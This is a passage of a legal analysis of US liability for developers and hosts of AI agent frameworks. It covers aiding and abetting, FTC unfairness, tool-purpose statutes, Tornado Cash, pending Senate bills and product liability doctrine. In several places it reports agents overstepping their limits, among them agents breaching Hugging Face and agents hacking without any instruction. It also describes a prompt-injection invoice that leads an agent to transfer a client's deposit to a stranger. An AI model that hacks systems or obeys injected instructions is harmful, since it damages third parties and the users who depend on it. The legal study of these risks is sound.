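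State law may be stricter, because *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes and state courts can develop their own rules for fraud. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong, but said that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank knows the transactions are helping a customer commit that wrong. A court that applied this rule to agents would not need proof that the host wanted the fraud to succeed. A detailed report from a victim would therefore matter far more than under *Cox*, although Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concurrence in *Cox* would have allowed a similar inference from knowledge in some cases.

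### Regulators and tools that deceive

Government agencies do not always have to prove aiding and abetting. For instance, a federal telemarketing rule forbids giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding finding out, that the telemarketer is violating the rule's main prohibitions. A host whose voice agents make thousands of fraudulent calls could not protect itself by refusing to read complaints.

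The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair practices, defined as those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm named this power as one basis for holding AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

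In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the defendant ran Qchex, a website that let people create cheques and send them by e-mail or post. Neovi did too little to verify that customers owned the bank accounts they drew cheques on. Over about six years it froze more than 13,000 Qchex accounts for fraud, and those accounts had been used to draw cheques for over $400 million. Many customers used Qchex honestly, and Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm. The Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had itself engaged in an unfair practice by running a system that produced and delivered cheques without proper verification. The FTC did not have to prove that Neovi intended the fraud.

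An agent host that lets any customer send invoices in a company's name would be worryingly similar to Qchex. A developer who only publishes code is less similar, since Neovi printed and delivered the cheques itself.

The FTC has since retreated from a broader theory about AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of supplying the means of deception because one feature could generate detailed customer reviews unrelated to the user's experience. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the FTC was condemning a tool because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set aside the order against Rytr. This suggests that a developer's regulatory risk depends partly on who runs the agency. *Neovi*, which rested on evidence of large actual losses, is a safer guide to the law than the original case against Rytr.

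### Statutes that judge a tool by its purpose

Some statutes ban certain kinds of tools. Under these statutes, a prosecutor or claimant must show that the developer's tool is of a banned kind, but need not show that the developer took part in any customer's wrongdoing.

Section 2512 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone to make, sell or possess a device that they know, or have reason to know, is by design "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. When Congress passed the law in 1968, a Senate committee gave examples such as a microphone disguised as a cigarette packet and a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. An ordinary tape recorder can also record a conversation secretly, but nothing in its design makes that its main use. The test therefore depends on a device's design, and in particular on whether the design serves concealment. A device built for spying is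 still banned if it has a few lawful uses, so this test is harder for a manufacturer to pass than the one in *Sony*.

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2512) bans selling devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, and software can count as such a device. StealthGenie was a phone app that secretly forwarded calls, messages and emails, marketed to people who suspected their partners of cheating. Its seller pleaded guilty in 2014 to selling and advertising an interception device and paid a $500,000 fine. A general agent framework can also read messages, but it does so for the person who installed it and has hundreds of other functions. A skill that hides on someone else's phone and forwards their messages would be much like StealthGenie. The statute also forbids advertising any device for use in secret interception, so careless marketing could get a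 developer into trouble even if the design could not.

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans tools for getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to circumvent a lock, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention, or if its maker markets it for circumvention. A tool with plenty of lawful uses can therefore still be illegal because of what its maker designed it for or how its maker markets it.

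In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the trial judge held explicitly that a tool could be lawful under *Sony* and still violate section 1201. A hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, on its website. The program's defenders said that people needed it to watch their own DVDs on computers running Linux. The appeals court upheld the judge's order against the website.

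The statute covers any "component, or part thereof", which settles a question still disputed in the NVIDIA case, whether a court can judge one part of a product separately from the whole. If a framework includes a skill for removing the locks from e-books, a court can judge that skill alone, however useful the rest may be. Website barriers can also count as locks. Ticketmaster succeeded against the ticket software company RMG partly on the theory that RMG's program circumvented a CAPTCHA, the test that asks visitors to prove they are human. A developer who advertises an agent as able to solve CAPTCHAs therefore takes a risk, regardless of how many of its users are honest.

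In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied these rules to a program that acted on its user's behalf. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the early levels of the game *World of Warcraft* unattended. The court found no secondary copyright infringement, the kind of claim that the Betamax defence covers, because players who used the bot broke Blizzard's terms without infringing its copyright. It still held MDY liable under section 1201, because Glider evaded the software that Blizzard used to detect bots and keep them out of the game.

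### Tornado Cash

The nearest software precedent for a framework that strangers run is Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the movement of money. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that records every payment. A user deposits a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that she made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. People can have honest reasons to hide their payments. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. Thieves, including North Korean hackers, also used it.

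In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Six users sued. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change or stop the central programs, so nobody could shut down the pools. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit held that these unchangeable programs were not "property" that the Treasury could block. The court reasoned that nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

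*Van Loon* is of limited help to framework developers because the court interpreted a sanctions statute and did not decide whether the people who wrote the code were liable for anything. A downloaded framework is also easier to control than the pools were. An operator can switch off its own copy, and the developer can change the next release, although the developer cannot switch off an operator's copy.

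The government had meanwhile charged one of the developers, Roman Storm, and a co-founder who remained abroad with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors relied on much more than the code in the pools. They said Storm and his partners ran the website through which most people used Tornado Cash, promoted a network of intermediaries that helped users withdraw money anonymously, and profited from a related token. Storm's lawyers answered that he never held users' money and could not stop the pools. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the argument that a business must control money to transmit it, and let the case go to trial.

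In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of the licensing conspiracy but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors had narrowed the licensing charge to the part of the law that covers moving money the defendant knows comes from crime. Storm asked Failla to overturn the verdict. In March 2026, before she had ruled, prosecutors asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges.

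The split verdict fits the idea that knowledge may be enough for one offence but not another, although juries do not give reasons. It shows that a developer who gives up control of the central code can still be exposed to liability through a website or a support service. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He promised not to bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers have no custody of users' assets. A later administration could reverse that policy.

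No comparable licence exists for running AI agents. But a company that hosts agents which hold and send customers' money might need a money-transmitter licence, whatever else the agents do.

### When the only wrongdoer is a stranger

Everything so far assumes that a user or customer did something wrong. Suppose instead that a small business uses an agent to pay its bills. A stranger sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to transfer a client's deposit from the business's account to his own, and the agent makes the transfer. The owner deceived nobody and knew nothing of the transfer, so she did not commit fraud, and the developer cannot have aided a fraud by her.

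The stranger did commit a wrong, so there is an act that the developer could in theory have assisted. He may also have violated the CFAA, the federal hacking law, which covers people who send a command to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it or its data. But it would be hard to show that the developer knowingly helped him. OpenClaw's maintainers publish warnings that prompt injection succeeds, but this is only general knowledge, like the gun manufacturers had. The stranger is not even a customer, and he defeats the developer's precautions, which makes the developer more like a locksmith whose lock was picked than a burglar's accomplice.

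A detailed warning makes the case closer. If a researcher told a host that a particular invoice was causing its agents to empty customers' accounts, and the host kept running them without a fix, the host would know about a specific, continuing theft and that its own servers were making each transfer. A state court following *Casey* might allow a claim, but a court following *Smith & Wesson* probably would not, because even a reckless host does not want its customers robbed.

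Purpose tests don't help the client either, because a framework that is vulnerable to prompt injection is not primarily useful for theft. The remaining claims are negligence and design defect, where the developer's general knowledge of prompt injection matters much more than it does in aiding and abetting.

### The Senate proposals on agent attacks

Sometimes an agent breaks into a computer even though neither a user nor a stranger told it to. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Houston law professor Gabriel Weil fears existing law might hold nobody responsible, even when the same act by a person would be a crime. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents brought the problem before Congress.

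The CFAA is hard to apply here because it requires intentional access. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Ohm told senators that the reports on Hugging Face would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would still not bring a CFAA charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees, arguing that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know its agents might hack.

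Bailey has the better reading of the statute. A company that keeps running agents after several break-ins knows of a risk, which may make it reckless. But the CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they first intentionally entered the computer. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger in a negligence suit.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to change the statute. On 29 September 2026 he announced plans for a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue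 AI risks, accountability*, describes only plans to do so.

The bill would amend the CFAA, according to a Taiwanese news summary by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both developers and operators. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

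This would be a drastic change for framework developers. Anyone who gives a capable model a command line should know that the resulting agent can hack, so a developer's liability would depend almost entirely on its safeguards. It would not matter whether a user gave the instruction, a stranger hid it in text the agent read, or nobody gave it, and the framework's lawful uses would be no defence. In the Australian fitness-class case, the member who only wanted a place would probably escape liability, while the companies behind the agent would have to defend their precautions.

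A court could treat the model provider, the framework developer or both as an agent's developer, because the ability to hack comes from the model's skill together with the framework's tools. A volunteer who published a free framework might then face prosecution for safeguards that a jury later thought inadequate. Prosecution is a harsh consequence for what is essentially carelessness, so the case for the bill's civil liability is stronger than the case for its criminal penalties.

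Other proposals would impose liability regardless of care. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, as well as a right for consumers to sue over attacks by agents. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

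The Trump administration also says it wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but through existing law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue this would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents define who must pay for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Relying on existing law means relying mostly on negligence and product liability, because the hacking statute and the rules on aiding and abetting both require a state of mind that a careless developer does not have.

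## Whether a framework is a product

In a product liability case, a court asks whether a defect in the thing the defendant supplied caused the harm. If a ladder collapses under a house painter, the manufacturer gains nothing by proving that it wanted nobody to fall, or that thousands of other painters climbed the same model safely. Likewise, if an agent wipes someone's business records, the framework's developer gains nothing by proving that most people use the framework lawfully. The framework's usefulness matters only later, when the court weighs it against the risks of the design.

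In American law, the two main kinds of claim over a defective product are negligence and strict liability. In principle, strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, but it applies only if the framework is a product and the developer was in the business of distributing it. A developer who avoids strict liability on either ground can still face a negligence claim. Both kinds of claim usually fail if the claimant lost only money.

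These rules come mostly from state courts. Many of them follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

### Software and ideas

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count. A downloaded framework is not tangible, so it must meet this similarity test to be a product. Like a ladder, it is distributed in identical copies to strangers, most of whom cannot inspect it for hidden faults.

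Courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability for harm caused by information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating wild ones they had picked. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. The court added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

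A framework is much closer to the compass, since people install it to move files and send messages, not to read its ideas. Skills are a less clear case because a skill may consist only of instructions in plain English, much like a how-to book. But a model acts on those instructions without the judgement a human reader could apply, so the compass still seems the better comparison.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

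Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, in April 2023. Ten months later he killed himself, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that product liability could not apply because the app was a service.

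In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about content, namely the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, but she also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway allowed the claims about design even though conversations had been the immediate cause of harm, because the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

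Conway drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the information it conveyed. Conway acknowledged that other courts disagreed about whether online platforms are products. A California judge had found Facebook more like a service, while the federal judge hearing the social media addiction cases had compared some of the platforms' functions to tangible goods.

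This reasoning suits agent frameworks better than it suits chatbots. When Chris Boyd's agent spammed his contacts, he was not acting on an idea it had given him, so a claim would concern the permissions, the defaults or the lack of a limit on sending. The result could differ if a user relied on a misleading tax report written by an agent. That complaint would be about information, and a court might treat it like the claim over the mushroom encyclopedia.

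The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. A framework developer would have a harder time making that argument when the output is a command that deletes a folder. The developer could argue instead that its source code is speech. The appeals court in the DeCSS case accepted that point but still upheld an order aimed at what the program did.

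### The suits of 2026

*Garcia* is a ruling by one trial judge, Conway, who had to assume that the allegations were true. She declined in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal at once, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes, and the case settled before anyone decided whether the app was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open, whereas Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) emphasises that Conway rejected the categorical argument against applying product liability. Both readings are fair, because she rejected the argument that such an app can never be a product but left the claimant to prove that her case concerned design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that early victories of this kind might give claimants false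 hope.

Several courts made decisions in related cases in 2026, but the best-known ones do not settle the issue:

- On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of a group of California suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in the California Superior Court. The order is procedural, and the name decides nothing. There were twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts.
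- In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The court in that case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out.
- In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit that blames ChatGPT for a murder and suicide. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had asked him to do so because of a similar case in state court, so he did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was a product.

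The *K.G.M.* verdict is the most useful of these for someone suing a framework developer because it shows that a claimant can lose the argument over whether something is a product and still win on negligence.

Other documents report only one side's arguments. In a motion of 15 May, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That argument would be weaker for a framework's fixed settings, which are the same in every copy. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI instead denies that it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

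Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and pleads each theory in both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both is sensible while it remains uncertain whether software is a product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also mention rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In November, a family sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging defective design among other wrongs, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026).

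### Free code and commercial distribution

Strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. A neighbour who sells an old lawnmower is not in that business. Courts give several reasons for the limit, including that a business can insure against accidents and spread their cost through its prices.

A volunteer who publishes a framework and earns nothing from it resembles a casual supplier more than a commercial one, even if 100,000 people download the code. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) supports this view. A New Jersey court had released a man before trial after using a risk-assessment formula developed by a charitable foundation, and the man allegedly killed someone days later. The Third Circuit held that the formula was not a product, partly because the foundation did not distribute it commercially. The decision is not binding precedent, however,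 and the court also reasoned that the formula was information and guidance, a description that fits software that carries out commands less well.

Negligence law does not require a sale. Someone who lends a friend a saw knowing that the blade is loose may have to pay if it injures the friend. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary carelessness in that work. Contributors to OpenClaw's foundation might qualify. The Act would not protect the foundation itself, and it would not obviously cover code that Peter Steinberger published as a personal project before the foundation took over.

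Under the Restatement, anyone who supplies a product in a commercial transaction is a distributor, even without a sale. This includes those who give products away to promote another commercial activity. A free framework that attracts customers to a paid hosting plan fits that description well, as does one that a model provider gives away to increase sales of its model. Character A.I. was also free, with an optional $9.99 monthly subscription, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not treat the free version differently.

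Some projects are harder to classify because they start as a hobby, accept sponsorship and later form a company to sell support. A court would probably look at the developer's business at the time it released the version that caused the harm. If that version dates from the hobby period, the company's later income should not make it a commercial release.

A developer that charges for a packaged framework clearly distributes it commercially. It may still argue that a hosted version is a service, because customers use the software on the developer's machines and receive no copy. *Garcia* makes that argument harder, since people could use Character A.I. through a web browser. The claim to be providing a service is more persuasive from a consultant who builds one agent to a single client's instructions, because the client is paying mainly for skilled work, which courts usually judge under a negligence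 standard.

### Framework or component

Because a framework needs a model, its developer may argue that it supplied only a component and that whoever assembled the agent should be liable for the whole. Section 5 of the same Restatement makes a component supplier liable in two situations. The first is when the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The second is when the component was sound, but the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

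Many complaints about agent frameworks would fall under the first rule. Suppose a framework is meant to require confirmation before deleting anything, but a programming error makes it skip that step. The fault is in the framework, whichever model the operator chose. Showing that the model proposed the deletion would not help the developer, because the confirmation step was meant to catch such proposals.

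The second rule matters when the framework works as intended but is dangerous with a particular model. In *Garcia*, Google argued that it had not made Character A.I., but Conway let the component claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app and supplied essential computing infrastructure. She also said that Google would not have supplied a component if the app's maker had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. By contrast, she cited a case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the car company Saturn but still had not participated substantially in integrating them.

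A developer that publishes a general framework looks more like the seat supplier, even if the framework connects to a dozen models, because most components have to fit into something. The developer's position is weaker if its engineers adapt the framework for one hospital, choose the model and write its instructions. A developer that ships the framework with a model already selected has arguably supplied the finished product, with the model as a component.

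The supplier of a safe part may also have to warn about what others will add to it. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold the US Navy equipment that needed asbestos insulation to work, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires an added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise the danger. A framework also requires an added part, the model. But the ruling covers only maritime law, and some states' rules are more favourable to manufacturers. California's Supreme Court held in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

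### Losing only money

Product liability compensates people for injuries and property damage, but generally not for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without either kind of harm. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers damaged only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships lost money on repairs and idle time. The Supreme Court, applying maritime law, held that the companies could not recover in tort. A buyer who wants protection against a machine failing can negotiate a warranty. Most states have a similar rule for products.

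A related rule in negligence generally prevents people who had no chance to negotiate with the defendant from recovering purely financial losses. A gas leak near Los Angeles that lasted from October 2015 to February 2016 drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover in negligence for lost income unaccompanied by injury or property damage. The court saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses should be able to sue. Exceptions apply mainly where the defendant and the claimant have a special relationship. For example, a restaurant owner was allowed to sue a contractor whose delays had kept the restaurant closed, although the contract was with the landlord.

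These rules could exclude a large share of the harm that agents do:

| What the agent does | Probable kind of loss |
|---|---|
| Pays a forged invoice | Economic |
| Orders 500 chairs instead of 50 | Economic |
| Takes someone's place in a fitness class | Economic, and very small |
| Erases family photographs | Disputed, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
| Overheats a laboratory freezer and ruins the samples | Property damage |
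| Disables a hospital system during an operation | Personal injury, if a patient suffers harm |

The dispute over data matters because agents work mostly with files. Deleting photographs does not harm the computer, so a developer can argue that nothing physical was damaged. The owner can reply that burning printed photographs would plainly destroy property. The owner has the better argument where the files existed before the framework was installed and had value of their own. However, a court could still class sales lost while a company restores its files as economic loss.

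Establishing that a framework is a product can hurt a claimant. Florida's Supreme Court decided in *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013) that the state's economic loss rule applies only to product liability. A Florida business that lost only money through an agent might therefore prefer to call the framework a service and sue for negligence. It would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty to protect its finances.

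The rule is well justified between a developer and an operator who can read the terms, compare products and buy insurance. The justification is weaker for a client whose deposit an agent sends to a thief, because the client chose neither the framework nor its settings and had no contract with the developer. But if courts abandoned the rule for all such clients, they would expose volunteer developers to every financial loss that follows a bug, and some of those losses could be enormous.

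### Licences and indemnities

OpenClaw's code carries the MIT License, a standard license that many free programs use. It provides the software "as is", which disclaims any promise about quality, and it excludes the authors' liability in both contract and tort. The disclaimer works well against an operator because, under the commercial code that most states have adopted, the words "as is" normally remove the implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use.

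Excluding tort liability is less reliable. Courts often enforce these exclusions between businesses in disputes over money or property damage, but many refuse if the defendant was grossly negligent. Under the Restatement, a disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury against the seller of a new product. An "as is" clause is therefore most useful for the financial losses that tort law already tends to exclude.

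The licence has even less effect on people who never accepted it. Boyd could have read it before installing OpenClaw, but his wife and the contacts who received the spam could not, and a contract cannot take away the rights of people who are not parties to it. Strict liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers. Florida extended it to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), after a road grader struck and killed a pedestrian, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia*.

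An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a claim. A hosting company might require its customers to repay it if their agents injure third parties. The injured person can still sue the company, and the indemnity only affects who finally pays. It is worth little if the customer is a student with no assets. The Apache License, another common free software licence, contains a narrower indemnity that does not make ordinary users pay for the contributors' own mistakes. Someone who redistributes the code and chooses to offer a warranty must protect the original contributors from claims arising out of that warranty.

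### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would remove most of these obstacles. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the manufacturer.

The bill classifies AI systems as products and defines them broadly enough to include software that merely facilitates actions by computational methods. That definition would almost certainly cover an agent framework, even one supplied without a model. Claimants could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or, without having to prove carelessness, an unreasonably dangerous defect. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer bar a claim by someone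 whose bank account an agent had emptied.

The bill would also affect volunteers, because its definition of a developer does not require a sale or a business. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system for their own use or for a third party's. The bill would also bar contracts and terms of use from waiving a person's rights or unreasonably limiting liability, which would put the exclusions in the MIT License at risk.

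One defence in the bill would protect a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. An open-source licence authorises everyone to change the code, so a developer who published a carefully built framework could struggle to use this defence if sued over somebody else's recklessly modified version.

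Operators would have reason to worry too. If a developer were insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, a claimant could hold the deployer (the person using or operating the system) liable to the same extent as the developer. The definition of deployer includes private users, so someone who installs a free framework written by penniless volunteers abroad could be liable for the volunteers' programming errors. This seems unreasonable for a private user who did not modify the framework, but more reasonable for a company that chose it to save money.

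The bill would replace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would allow four years to sue and would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that covering earlier harm could raise concerns about fairness and due process.

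The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day Durbin introduced it. More senators signed on in March 2026, among them Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine, but at the end of August PolicyRisk still listed the bill's status as introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present term ends in early January 2027.

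## Whether the design was defective

To prove that an agent framework was defective, the claimant has to show that the developer should have built it differently or explained its dangers better. It is not enough that an agent built with the framework did harm, because any program that can delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones.

Lawyers usually sort product defects into the three categories in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*: defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own plan, such as a cracked rung in one ladder out of thousands, and the manufacturer is liable for it however careful it was. Copies of a program are identical, so most claims about software concern its design. A programming error that skips a confirmation step is hard to classify, because every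 copy contains the error but the developer never intended it. If a court called that a manufacturing defect, the developer would be liable even if it had tested the program carefully.

### Safer designs and their costs

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is "not reasonably safe" without it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, writes that a claimant must prove both, so showing that a safer design existed is not enough. In Texas, too, a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if there was no alternative design, as Chief Justice Nathan Hecht wrote in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a 2015 case about a mobile lift.

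OpenClaw by default runs shell commands without asking for approval, and alternative designs are easy to find. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval before it edits files or runs commands, and how OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with approval rules. These products prove that confirmation steps are feasible, but not that they are worth the interruption.

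California weighs the same considerations but makes the claimant's task easier. Ray Barker, a building worker, was filling in for a high-lift loader's regular operator when a load of lumber seemed to tip on sloping ground. He jumped out of the way, but a falling piece struck him. His expert said the loader needed outriggers, mechanical arms that steady a machine against the ground. The manufacturer's expert replied that outriggers would only have given the loader the capability of a crane, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

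The state's Supreme Court reversed that verdict because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test. Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, held that a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. The jury may consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. Once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Tobriner put this burden on the manufacturer because manufacturers have most of the technical information. The jury also judges with hindsight, so a manufacturer can lose even if it took reasonable care.

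That burden could be decisive against a developer that never measured how often its agents go wrong. But the reason for it is weaker when the code is public and runs on other people's machines, because the claimant's expert can read the code and the developer may have no better record of accidents than anyone else.

The framework's lawful uses count in this balance, though for less than a developer might hope. Tobriner's test compares the risks with the benefits of the *challenged design*. If the claimant complains that the agent pays strangers without asking, the relevant benefit is the time people save by not being asked. Everybody could still use the framework lawfully if the agent asked first. The argument about the crane is much stronger when the claimant says the framework should have had no command line, since that would be a different product.

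### What an ordinary user expects

*Barker* also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* traces this test to warranty law and the balancing test to negligence, and notes that a product may pass one and fail the other. Some states rely mainly on consumer expectations. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* gives Nevada's version, under which a product is defective if it was more dangerous than a user with ordinary knowledge would contemplate. The European Union's test also depends on the safety people may expect.

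The consumer expectations test appeals to claimants because they may not need an expert. In an earlier California case, a bus passenger thrown from her seat relied on photographs showing that there was no bar within reach, because jurors know what happens when a bus turns sharply. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California reserved the test for cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect, such as when a car explodes while waiting at traffic lights. The driver in *Soule* had her ankles crushed when a wheel broke loose in a collision and the floor of her car crumpled. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash.

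*Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a California Court of Appeal decision, shows how this limit can defeat a claim. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in a four-day-old Tesla with its doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her. At trial she relied only on consumer expectations and gave up the balancing test. The court held that people have no shared assumptions about how a car should guard against a toddler in that situation. It added that an unexpected injury cannot be enough, because almost every injury is unexpected. The trial judge had said Harcourt might be right that the car was defective, but she had abandoned the balancing test, which could have proved it.

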